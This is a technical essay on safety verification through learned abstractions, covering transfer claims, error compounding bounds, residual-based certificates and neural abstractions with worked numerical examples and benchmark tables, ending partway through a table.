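# Learned abstractions in safety verification: who checks the abstraction

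## How a safety proof passes through an abstraction

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, for instance that a reactor's temperature never exceeds a limit. Unlike testing, which samples a system's behaviour, a proof covers all of it. Most systems that people worry about are too big or too messy to prove things about directly, so engineers write the proof for a simpler model, called an *abstraction*, and carry the result back to the real system, called the *concrete system*. For decades they derived the abstraction by hand from equations they already trusted. Now a neural network often learns it from data, so the safety argument also depends on the claim that the learned abstraction matches the concrete system, and somebody has to check that claim.

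### States, cells and encoders

A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it does next. For a car, that might be position, speed and heading. A *transition* is one step from a state to the next. If the current state alone determines the next one, a function f describes the system by x' = f(x), where x' is the state one step after x. If something controls the system, the next state also depends on an action, and the rule that picks an action in each state is a *policy*.

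When the outcomes of actions are random, the system can be modelled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. Usually it also has a reward for each step and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the distribution depends only on the present state and action. Once the policy is fixed, the safety question is how likely the process is to ever enter an unsafe state.

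The standard way to answer such questions by machine is model checking, in which a program explores every run of a model. This works only if the model has finitely many states, but a physical system has a continuum of them. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) use the example of a vehicle that crosses a 50-by-40 area to a goal while keeping at least 5 units from an obstacle. They divide each of its three dimensions (two for position, one for heading) into ten intervals. This gives 1,000 cells, each of which becomes a single state of the abstraction.

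The function that maps a concrete state to its representation in the abstraction is the *encoder*, and its output is the *latent state*. On a grid, the encoder simply looks up which intervals the numbers fall in. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten intervals in each of twenty dimensions make 10^20 cells, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. So people train a neural network as the encoder, to compress images or a history of observations into a short list of numbers, and train another network to predict how those numbers change under each action. The result is a *world model*. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that such a model is safe. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it may favour the very actions whose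 outcomes the model overestimates.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs, that is, the smallest L with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For example, the update rule f(x) = 0.9x + 5 has L = 0.9, so two states that are 10 apart will be 9 apart one step later. If we know a function's Lipschitz constant, we can use a measurement of the function at one state to bound its values at nearby states.

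### Erring on the safe side

An abstraction leaves out detail, so it will be wrong about something, but its errors can be made harmless to a safety proof. Peper and colleagues call an abstraction conservative if its cells cover every concrete state and every starting state, and if it has a transition from cell A to cell B whenever some concrete state in A can step into B. To build one, they apply f to a whole cell, enclose the result in a box, and add a transition to every cell that the box touches. The box is usually bigger than the result, so the abstraction includes some transitions that the vehicle can't make. This is called *overapproximation*, because the abstraction has all the behaviour of the concrete system and some extra. So if no run of the abstraction is unsafe, no run of the concrete system is unsafe either.

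The same idea works for software and for neural networks. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives the condition for a single operation. Applying the real operation to everything an abstract element represents must give results that all lie within the set represented by the abstract operation's output. When such operations are chained through a network's layers, the final set contains every output the network could produce.

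A check is *sound* if, given its stated assumptions, it never reports "safe" when the concrete system is unsafe. It is *complete* if it reports "safe" whenever the system is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "can't tell" is sound. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good controller for the original system may therefore still exist when the search for one fails on a sound abstraction. The extra moves an abstraction permits can add up to a *spurious counterexample*, an unsafe run that the concrete system can't follow. The usual remedy is to split the cells along that run and try again.

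Peper and colleagues list four mistakes that inexperienced modellers tend to make, each of which breaks soundness. Modellers leave part of the state space uncovered, miss transitions, prune behaviour that looks degenerate without proving that the pruning is harmless, or translate the safety property carelessly. In a correct translation, if the limit is 80 and a cell runs from 75 to 85, the whole cell has to count as unsafe.

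### Three claims, and where the regress starts

Written out in full, an argument of this kind makes three claims.

- The *property claim*: the safety property holds in the abstraction.
- The *transfer claim*: the abstraction stands in the relation to the concrete system that lets the result carry over. That relation is the *transfer condition*.
- The *checker claim*: whatever established the transfer condition deserves trust.

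Most of the visible mathematics goes into the property claim, which is probably the part least likely to be wrong. The transfer claim makes that mathematics relevant to the concrete model. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) stresses that a formal abstraction has a definite relation to the concrete model and "isn't just a mere approximation" of it.

A hand-derived abstraction gets its transfer claim from how it is built. The grid construction starts from f and adds every transition that f could cause, so anyone who accepts f and the arithmetic must also accept the transfer condition. The function f is itself someone's description of a physical object, and the object may behave differently. But equations from physics tend to have known limits. An engineer who treats air as incompressible knows that this fails as speeds approach the speed of sound. Wang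 and colleagues write that a physics simulator may carry explicit validity assumptions, while a learned simulator carries assumptions about its data and about how well it generalises.

*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a temperature model for a data centre that engineers built in the early 2010s from measurements at about a hundred points. The model compressed the readings to ten or fewer numbers and predicted how they would respond to new cooling settings. It learned its representation from data, much as a modern world model does, but it also had an error bound derived from the mathematics of the approximation. The bound was a few per cent for settings inside the range of the measurements and about ten per cent outside it, and nobody was to rely on the model more than some tens of seconds ahead. Obtaining the bound required a linear model, with constants that engineers had to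 calibrate separately for each building. Ghosh argues that neural world models still have no accepted equivalent of that bound.

Training a neural network lowers its average error on the data, but doesn't force its predictions to enclose what the system will actually do. Somebody has to establish the transfer condition afterwards, with a solver, a statistical test or perhaps another network that estimates the first one's error. Each of these relies on assumptions that must themselves be checked or trusted. This regress can only stop at a *trusted base*, the things that one must believe without further checking.

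*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) proves a transfer theorem for cells in the latent space of a learned encoder. If the encoder maps a concrete state x into cell q, and every path of the abstraction from q satisfies the property, then the concrete run from x satisfies it too. The theorem still requires someone to show that the abstraction's transitions include all the real ones. If nobody knows the system's equations, the evidence for that has to come from data plus assumptions about the system.

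Another approach is to write the world model as a program and verify that the program reproduces the declared rules exactly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) states that the transition rule then no longer adds error, and that any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, the step that turns the world into the program's symbols.

### A proof that goes through

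In a simple example, the state is a single number x between 0 and 100, and the true rule is x' = 0.9x + 5. A learner who doesn't know this rule fits x' = 0.88x + 6 to data. The abstraction uses x itself, so the encoder does nothing. The property to prove is that every run starting at or below 60 stays below 80.

The two rules differ by |0.02x − 1|, which is 1 at both ends of the range and 0 in the middle, so the one-step model error ε is at most 1. To overapproximate the true system, the abstraction allows any next state within 1 of the learned prediction. The highest next state it allows from x is therefore 0.88x + 7, which is 59.8 at x = 60 and lower for smaller x. So no run that starts at or below 60 can rise above 60, which means it cannot reach 80.

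The region from 0 to 60 is a *certificate*, an object whose validity implies safety, and anyone can check it with a single inequality. The learned rule predicts 58.8 from 60, so the proof would still hold if ε were as large as 1.2.

### How strongly can one claim the match?

The calculation of ε used the true rule, which in practice nobody has. What people can establish about the error comes in three strengths.

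The strongest guarantee, and the one the proof used, is that the error is at most ε at every state in a stated region. Deriving it from finitely many measurements requires an assumption about the error between them. Suppose the measured error is at most 1 at x = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the error is known to change by at most 0.02 per unit of x. Every state in that range is within 5 of a measured one, so the error is at most 1.1 throughout, which is still small enough for the proof to hold. Samari and colleagues sort data-driven guarantees into statistical ones, ones that rest on Lipschitz continuity, as in this example, and ones that use known structure such as monotonicity. Lipschitz and structural assumptions can yield guarantees for every state, but finite data alone can't confirm the assumptions.

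A weaker claim bounds the average error over some distribution of states. If all states between 0 and 100 are equally likely, the average error in the example is 0.5. The proof can't use this average because it needs a bound that holds at whatever state the system is in. The average would also be 0.5 if the error were 50 on one state in a hundred and zero on the rest.

The last kind of claim holds with probability 1 − δ over the data that the tester drew, so δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose the tester draws 300 states at random and finds an error of at most 1 on all of them. If more than 1% of the distribution had a larger error, all 300 draws would miss those states with probability below 0.99^300, or about 0.05. So with 95% confidence the error exceeds 1 on at most 1% of the distribution. People often confuse the 5% chance of an unlucky draw with the 1% of states that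 may still have a larger error. More data shrinks both, but it doesn't help with states that the distribution never produces.

Guarantees based on sampling can also be weaker than they look. Peper and colleagues sample 10,000 transitions of their vehicle and bound the total probability of all unseen transitions. With N samples, of which c transitions appeared exactly once, the bound is c/N + (2√2 + √3)·√(ln(3/δ)/N). For c = 12 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.0935. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that their abstraction contains every transition with a probability of at least 10% under uniform sampling. But their grid has 1,000 cells of equal size, so no single transition can have a probability above 0.1%. Their conclusion is therefore a *vacuous bound*, one so loose that it rules nothing out. The bound on the total probability is still informative, since a new random sample will show an unseen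 transition less than one time in ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would take about 85 million samples under the same formula.

### The same proof with a false conclusion

Now suppose the true system still follows x' = 0.9x + 5 at or below 55 but follows x' = x + 5 above 55, where the learner has no data. This gap can easily arise because a run that starts at or below 55 never rises above 55. Its highest possible next state is 54.5, so even years of ordinary operation would never reach the dangerous region. The learner fits the same rule as before and finds the same error of at most 1 on every state tested.

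| Step | Original system | Highest value the abstraction allows | Changed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 65 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 75 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 59.3 | 80 |

Starting from x = 60, the changed system reaches the limit in four steps, so the conclusion about the concrete system is false. The proof about the abstraction is still correct, and a proof checker would still accept it. The transfer claim failed because the error at x = 60 is 6.2, and the proof allowed for an error of at most 1.2.

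The statistical test doesn't catch this. Its 95% statement is still true of the distribution the tester sampled, but that distribution stops at 55. The Lipschitz argument fails too. The next state jumps from 54.5 to 60 as x crosses 55, so the true rule no longer has a Lipschitz constant, and the assumption that was supposed to cover the unmeasured states is false at the jump.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes the same failure in a warehouse. A delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut that promises a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts that drive there never appeared in the data. Delgrange calls an abstraction a contract between the learned model and the environment that somebody has to maintain as the agent's policy changes,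 and criticizes current estimates of abstraction error for often assuming a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified.

In the numerical example, that remedy would mean claiming ε = 1 only up to 55. The proof then fails even for runs that start at 55, because the abstraction allows a next state of 55.4, which is outside the region with data. The correct report is "can't tell", although every start at or below 55 is safe. A method that is sound but not complete can fail to prove a true safety claim, and that limitation seems well worth accepting here.

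### Where AI safety relies on such stand-ins

The most explicit case is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024. In their proposal, a mathematical world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world, and a mathematical safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification *relative to the world model*. The certificate proves this property claim, but it can't establish the transfer claim that the world model accurately describes the world.

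Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, a British public research funder, as director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to develop languages in which people can formally model and "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains. Dalrymple has since explained, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that the programme had dropped its funding track for specialised machine learning, because general frontier models would probably soon supply most of those abilities, and would broaden its verification tools instead. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's stated reasons were speed of impact and better human oversight of AI-run research, but software is also a domain where the transfer claim is comparatively easy, because a programming language, unlike a warehouse, can have an exact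 written definition.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. An outsider who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system. One partial answer in the thesis is to monitor at run time whether observations still fit the mathematical model. In the example above, such a monitor would raise an alarm after one step, because the observed value is 65 and the abstraction allows at most 59.8. That would leave three steps before the limit, and whether that is enough depends on what the operators can do in that time.

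Assessments of language models also rely on abstractions, but much more loosely. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment, including features from *sparse autoencoders*. These are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Here the language model is the concrete system and the features are the abstraction. There is no proof, and investigators use the features as evidence alongside other tests. But anyone who draws a conclusion about the model from a feature is still making a transfer claim, and that claim relies on an abstraction that another network learned.

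## How a small model error grows into a large error in the guarantee

The proof about a number between 0 and 100 applied the one-step error ε to only one step at a time. Every next state that the abstraction allowed was inside the certified region again, so errors could not build up. Many safety claims have no such region. They rely on running the abstraction for N steps, or on computing the probability of a failure within N steps, and an error made at step 1 may be much larger by step N. How much the error grows depends on whether the system is random and on how the system changes small differences between states.

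### Random systems

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that in every state, under the same policy, the abstraction's distribution over next states is within ε of the concrete system's. Then take any event that the first N steps decide, such as "the robot hits something within N steps". Its probabilities in the two systems differ by at most

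1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε.

In the proof, known as a *coupling* argument, the two systems run side by side from the same state. Two distributions at distance ε share 1 − ε of their probability, so the two next states can be drawn jointly in a way that each follows its own distribution and they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. If they are equal, the same construction works for the next step. The runs therefore stay together for all N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N, and when they do, the event happens in both or in neither. The simpler bound Nε comes from adding up the probability of separating at each step, which is at most ε, over N steps.

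Bian and Abate (2017) proved this bound in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* for Markov chains with labelled states, including chains with a continuum of states, and showed that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, one system never reaches a certain state, while the other enters it with probability ε at every step. If that state is a failure, the first system is like a model that leaves out a rare accident, which is an easy mistake for a learned model to make.

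With ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, Nε equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. The exact expression gives 0.63, so the concrete system could fail in 63% of runs even when the failure probability computed on the abstraction is zero. To add no more than one percentage point to the failure probability over 1,000 steps, ε has to be at most about 0.00001.

The bound works well over a few steps. Bian and Abate model a resort's weather by whether it rains and a humidity between 0 and 1. They divide the humidity range into 1,000 intervals and ask how likely it is to rain on two consecutive days within the next three. The abstraction gives 0.3654, with a stated error of at most 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.3658.

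How much the error grows depends heavily on the wording of the transfer condition. Bian and Abate examine a weaker condition from earlier work, which compares probabilities only for whole groups of related states. They build a chain of states whose chance of reaching a target rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, in steps of at most ε. Each state is similar to its neighbours, so the weaker condition treats the whole chain as one group. It therefore counts a system that moves to one end of the chain as similar to a system that moves to the other end, even though exactly one of them will have reached the target a step later.

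### Discounting and the simulation lemma

Much of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. A discount factor γ has the same effect as a process that stops with probability 1 − γ before each step. Let p be the largest possible probability that the coupled runs part before the process stops. For this to happen the process must continue, with probability γ, and the runs must then either part at once or stay together and part later. So p = γ(ε + (1 − ε)p), which gives

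p = γε/(1 − γ + γε) ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

This bounds the difference in expected discounted reward between the two systems, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the abstraction has them right, and the total is multiplied by 1 − γ so that it also lies between 0 and 1. Here 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the earlier N. With ε = 0.001, the simple bound is 0.099 for γ = 0.99 and 0.999 for γ = 0.999. The sharper form gives 0.5 for γ = 0.999.

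Results of this kind go back to the *simulation lemma* of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted an algorithm that learns to act almost optimally in a reasonable number of steps, and needed to know how accurate its model had to be. The lemma requires every transition probability and every reward to be within some tolerance of the true value. The proof sets aside the runs that use a very improbable transition, and for the others it turns the tolerance into a percentage error that compounds from step to step. The resulting bound is quite loose. For 100 states, 100 steps and a target error of 0.1 in the average reward, the constants in the proof require a tolerance below 10^-12, while the coupling argument needs only 2 × 10^-5 if the rewards are exact.

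Later versions of the lemma use total variation. Without the scaling factor, the usual bound is γε/(1 − γ)², which is the bound above divided by 1 − γ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this usual bound becomes vacuous when γ is close to 1. The standard proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They derive the sharper form by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, and their worst case is again a model that differs by a small leak from one state to another.

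When a planner picks the best policy according to the model, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the better one's.

Kearns and Singh's algorithm merges all the states that the agent has rarely visited into one absorbing state with no reward. Since real rewards are never negative, a policy's value in this reduced model can't exceed its value in the real system. The equivalent for safety would be to count every rarely visited state as unsafe.

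A discounted bound can be misleadingly small because it gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a failure now. A claim that a robot avoids collisions for 500 steps therefore needs the undiscounted bound. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a short simulated run used for planning, even if accurate throughout, does not establish a long-term safety condition, because the decision may have consequences after the run ends.

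### Deterministic systems

Total variation is the wrong measure for a deterministic system. If the next state is 20.00 and the model predicts 20.01, the true and predicted distributions each put all their probability on a different point. Their total variation distance is 1, so the bound is vacuous after one step. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this partly explains learned models' bad reputation. In practice, a one-step error that the theory doesn't cover may be more of a problem than the accumulation of errors.

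So let ε now be a distance, the largest gap between the predicted and the actual next state from any given state. Write f for the true rule, f̂ for the learned one, and e_t for the distance between the two runs after t steps. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, then

e_{t+1} = |f̂(x̂_t) − f(x_t)| ≤ |f̂(x̂_t) − f(x̂_t)| + |f(x̂_t) − f(x_t)| ≤ ε + L·e_t.

Each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the old one by at most L. Starting from e_0 = 0, this gives

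e_N ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(N−1)) = ε(L^N − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Nε if L = 1. For ε = 0.01 the bound grows as follows.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, the dynamics are *contracting*. Old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, so the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), here 0.1, and a guarantee with that margin holds for a run of any length. When L is above 1, a better model helps surprisingly little. At L = 1.1, making the model ten times as accurate adds only about 24 steps within the same tolerance, whereas at L = 1 it allows ten times as many steps.

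The bound can still be far too pessimistic. In the earlier example, ε was 1 and L was 0.9, so the bound settles at 10. But the true and learned rules both tend towards 50, and when both start at 60, their runs are never more than 0.71 apart.

The same argument works with the Lipschitz constant of the learned rule, as in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026). This can be convenient, because anyone with the network's weights can study it, whereas the true rule may be unknown. But ε then has to hold at the states the concrete run visits, whereas with the true rule's constant it has to hold at the states the simulated run visits. People who confuse the two can measure the error at the wrong states.

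In continuous time, ε bounds the error in the rate of change, and the distance e(t) between the runs satisfies e' ≤ λe + ε. Grönwall's lemma, a standard result on such inequalities, then gives

e(t) ≤ ε(e^(λt) − 1)/λ.

Here λ is a *one-sided* Lipschitz constant. *Stability of step size control based on a posteriori error estimates* (2023) uses the condition ⟨f(u) − f(v), u − v⟩ ≤ λ|u − v|², where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Unlike an ordinary Lipschitz constant, λ can be negative, and then the error bound settles at ε/|λ|. For the rule x' = −x, where x' now stands for the rate of change, the ordinary constant is 1 and the one-sided constant is −1. After 10 units of time, the ordinary constant gives an error bound of about 22,000ε, while the one-sided constant gives about ε.

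Engineers can sometimes achieve contraction with a good feedback controller, which pulls the system back towards its intended path. But *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that L is usually greater than 1 for chaotic systems and for robots that push and grasp things. It proposes a network that predicts the state N steps ahead directly, which avoids the repeated multiplication by L, but the function gets harder to learn as N grows. Skipping the intermediate states is also a drawback for safety, because a correct prediction for step 50 doesn't rule out a collision at step 20.

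Many systems are both random and smooth. For these, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the model's error with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so a prediction close to the true outcome counts as a small error. Most bounds for learned latent models build on similar distances.

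### Why an average error is not enough

All these rules assume that ε holds in every state the runs can reach. What training usually provides is an average.

A model that is perfect on 99.9% of visits and completely wrong on the other 0.1% has a mean total variation error of 0.001. So does a model that is off by 0.001 everywhere. For a fixed policy and a fixed distribution of starting states, the two models get the same guarantee. This is because the probability that the coupled runs first diverge at a given step is no greater than the mean error over the states visited at that step, so the sum of these means bounds the probability that the runs diverge at all. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma in this averaged form.

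Suppose a planner searches the first model for actions with high predicted reward and finds a route through the states where the model is wrong. Those states may go from 0.1% of visits to 50%, which raises the mean error from 0.001 to 0.5. The second model's error stays at 0.001 whatever the planner does.

A bound can include a correction for the change of policy. The bound in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has one term for the model's error on the collected data and another for how far the new policy diverges from the policy that collected them. If the divergence is large, the bound is vacuous. The alternative is to measure the error again under the new policy, which means running that policy in the concrete system before anyone has shown that it is safe.

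### Several abstractions in a row

Safety arguments often use more than one abstraction. An engineer might learn a latent model of a robot from camera images and then divide the latent space into a grid of cells for a model checker. If the latent model has a one-step total variation error of ε₁ relative to the robot, and the grid has an error of ε₂ relative to the latent model, then the grid's error relative to the robot is at most ε₁ + ε₂ by the triangle inequality. Bian and Abate use this inequality when they compress an abstraction a second time.

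Suppose the model checker finds a failure probability of 0.01 over 100 steps on the grid, with ε₁ = 0.0002 and ε₂ = 0.0001. Over those 100 steps, the two errors add 0.02 and 0.01 to the bound, so the robot's failure probability is at most 0.04. The abstractions account for 0.03 of that bound, and a better policy would not reduce that part.

Errors measured as distances can be added only if they are in the same units. If the grid's error is 0.01 in latent space, and the map from latent states back to positions has a Lipschitz constant of 50 metres per unit, the robot may be up to half a metre from where the grid puts it. Similarly, each layer of a transformer, the network inside most language models, can enlarge or shrink an error from the layer before.

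The guarantees' failure probabilities δ also add up. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. If five links each have δ = 0.05, the joint guarantee may fail with probability up to 0.25. For 99% confidence across five links, each link needs a δ of about 0.002.

The guarantee holds only if all of its assumptions hold together. If the latent model's error bound assumes that the lighting never changes, and it does change, we can't just add a known amount to the total error, because the total error no longer has a bound. The links also depend on one another. The grid's error bound must cover every latent state that the encoder can produce in operation, and a test on the latent states from the training data doesn't establish that.

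### Bounding the error of a single prediction

The growth rules are so pessimistic because they bound the error of every run in advance. Engineers who work with reduced-order models, which are compressed models of physical systems, often have a more useful bound on the error of a particular prediction.

Suppose the full model is a system of equations Ax = b with a million unknowns, and the reduced model quickly returns an approximate solution x̃. Anyone can substitute x̃ into the equations and compute the *residual* r = b − Ax̃, the amount by which they fail to balance. Since A(x − x̃) = r, the unknown error obeys

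|x − x̃| ≤ |r|/α,

where α is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector. Nothing on the right-hand side requires the true solution x. *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (2014) gives a bound of this form for equations that describe steady states, with a lower bound in place of α where the exact value is too costly. Engineers do the expensive part of the calculation beforehand, so that each new prediction gets its own error bound almost at once. According to *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019), such bounds also guide the construction of the reduced model itself.

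The residual alone isn't enough to show that the error is small, since with α = 0.01 a residual of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.1. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) warns that the error can be large despite a small residual when the system is close to resonance or when errors accumulate over time. For that reason, *NeuroForge* (2026), which predicts fluid flows with neural networks, uses the residual only to rank its predictions by how much to trust them.

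For systems that change over time, the residual replaces ε in the growth rule, so the bound also grows exponentially. *Time-series machine-learning error models for approximate solutions to parameterized dynamical systems* (2019) notes that such bounds are often of little practical use and that the Lipschitz constants they need are hard to compute. Neural networks add another difficulty. *Casimir-electrostatic pull-in in nanoelectromechanical actuators* (2026) trains one on the equation of motion of a tiny electrode and notes that the training loss is a mean square over sampled times, so it limits neither the largest residual nor the residual between samples. One of the paper's error bounds was so large that the computation overflowed.

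Ghosh holds learned world models to the standard of the older tradition. For every action it proposes, a model in a critical control loop should either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't. Ghosh finds each of the available substitutes inadequate. Disagreement among several networks often correlates with error but doesn't bound it. Statistical calibration gives real guarantees, but they are weakest under the unfamiliar conditions in which an operator most needs them. One recent theorem shows that a certain kind of encoder recovers the world's true variables, but only if those variables are Gaussian and follow fairly simple dynamics, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of any particular prediction. Ghosh's main example of the older tradition is a system that Ghosh helped build, tested in a single facility. Still, the standard seems right for any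 system where one bad action can't be undone.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the lack of such a bound is due to the neural network. The task is to predict the electrical impedance of a catheter electrode that touches heart muscle. Small networks predict both the electric potential and the current, in a form that meets the boundary conditions exactly and conserves charge. By a classical theorem, the energy of such a potential gives a lower bound on the impedance, and the energy of such a current gives an upper bound. A separate program computes both bounds without using the networks' internals.

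All 32 test intervals contained the true value. They were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it. Statistical intervals calibrated to cover 90% of cases covered none of the 14 tests outside the range.

The method also exposed some bad predictions. A larger network, which predicted the potential freely at each grid point, had a typical error of only 0.36 millivolts on a one-volt field, but the impedance computed from its output was about 98% too low. This happened because some grid cells were only nanometres thick, so a tiny voltage error across them produced a very large false electric field. The certified intervals for this network were correct but more than a thousand times as wide as the impedance.

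*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) similarly derives upper and lower error bounds for networks trained to satisfy known equations. A neural network's individual predictions can therefore have certified error bounds if the equation is known. The certificate applies only to the stated equation, and Dovelos is clear that whether that equation describes living tissue is a separate question.

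A world model learned from observation has no such equation. For a warehouse with forklifts in it, nobody can write down equations into which a prediction could be substituted, so there is no residual to compute. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) tries to do without an equation by computing a reliable horizon from the learned model's *Jacobian*, the matrix that describes how the model stretches small differences around each state. The method abstains where the dynamics don't expand or contract clearly enough. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, the measured stretching was almost uninformative about how the error grew. Even where the method works, the Jacobian supplies only the growth rate L. The starting error ε must be measured against the concrete system, and in the experiments on chaotic systems Wang checks it only through an average one-step error.

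## Proving the error bound for every state

Whether anyone can prove an error bound for every state in a region depends on what they know about the concrete system. They may have its equations or only measurements of it. If the system steers by camera, they may not even be able to describe the images it could receive.

### With known equations

A system can be hard to verify even when its exact equations are known, which is a reason to learn a model of it. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) gives the example of a water tank whose level x changes at the rate x' = 1.5 − √x. The slope of √x is infinite at zero, so this rule has no Lipschitz constant on a region that includes an empty tank. Flow*, an established program for computing which states a nonlinear system can reach, uses derivatives of the rule and gives no result for this example.

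Abate and colleagues instead train a small neural network N to imitate the rule f, and then prove a bound on its error. They first use gradient descent to fit N to f at a finite set of sampled states. A solver, dReal, then searches the entire region for a state where the error exceeds a proposed bound ε. Because dReal decides whether formulas about real numbers have a solution, its search also covers the states between the samples. If it finds such a state, they add that state and some new samples from nearby to the training data and resume training. If it proves that no such state exists, the bound holds for the whole region. This loop is usually called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*.

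The definition allows for a concrete system that is itself uncertain. Suppose the system obeys x' = f(x) + d, where the disturbance d can take any value of size at most w at any moment. Then N defines a *neural abstraction* with error bound ε on a region X if

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε − w for every x in X,

and the abstraction is the system x' = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε.

According to the soundness theorem, every run of the concrete system within X is also a run of the abstraction. This holds because, at every moment of such a run, the state changes at the rate f(x) + d, which differs from N(x) by at most |f(x) − N(x)| + |d| ≤ (ε − w) + w = ε. The abstraction allows every disturbance up to size ε, including the one equal to this difference, so it can follow the concrete run exactly. If no run of the abstraction reaches an unsafe state, then no concrete run within X does either. The theorem doesn't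 apply to a run that leaves X.

This theorem has no Lipschitz constant and no term that grows with time. The growth happens in the next step, when a program computes every state that the abstraction can reach with the disturbance acting throughout. Suppose ε = 0.1 for the water tank. The network may overstate the rate by 0.1 and the disturbance may add another 0.1, so the abstraction's level can rise at a rate of up to 1.7 − √x. After 2 time units it is at most about 1.56, while the true level is about 1.30. The benchmark's limit is 2, so the proof succeeds. With the same ε, the proof could fail for runs longer than about 3.2 time units, although the true level doesn't pass 2 until about 5.75.

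The networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. As long as the same units are active, the network is a linear function plus a constant. It therefore divides the region into flat-sided pieces with one such function in each, and a program called SpaceEx can compute the reachable states. Twelve units have 4,096 possible on-off patterns, but only 29 pieces occur in the steam governor benchmark.

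| Model | Dimensions | Flow* (seconds) | Neural abstraction (seconds) | Solver's share (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 | 215 | 194 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 62 | 219 | 177 |
| Exponential | 2 | failed after 1,034 | 308 | 278 |
| Water tank | 1 | no result | 49 | 0.001 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | no result | 19 | 0.5 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | no result | 59 | 15 |

Flow* is much faster on the two models where it works, by a factor of about 165 on the jet engine. The new method is useful for the other four. All six models are small, and the proofs cover at most 2 time units. The hard part is proving the transfer claim. In the three slowest cases the solver takes 80 to 90% of the time, while computing the reachable states never takes more than 5.5 seconds.

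A more traditional abstraction divides the region into a regular mesh of triangles and interpolates within each. For the jet engine, a mesh of 8 pieces has an error bound of 1.33, while networks with about 9 pieces average 0.11. Some of that gap may come from how the bounds are computed, since the mesh's bound follows from a general formula and the solver checks the network's actual error. Training can fail, and on the exponential model only five of ten runs with the smallest network reached a certified error of 0.5 or less within five minutes.

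### Precision, speed and dimension

A coarser abstraction is usually quicker to build and sometimes quicker to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compared three kinds of network on the same benchmarks. These are the averages for the second non-Lipschitz model.

| Learned rule | Error bound | Pieces | Computing reachable states (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
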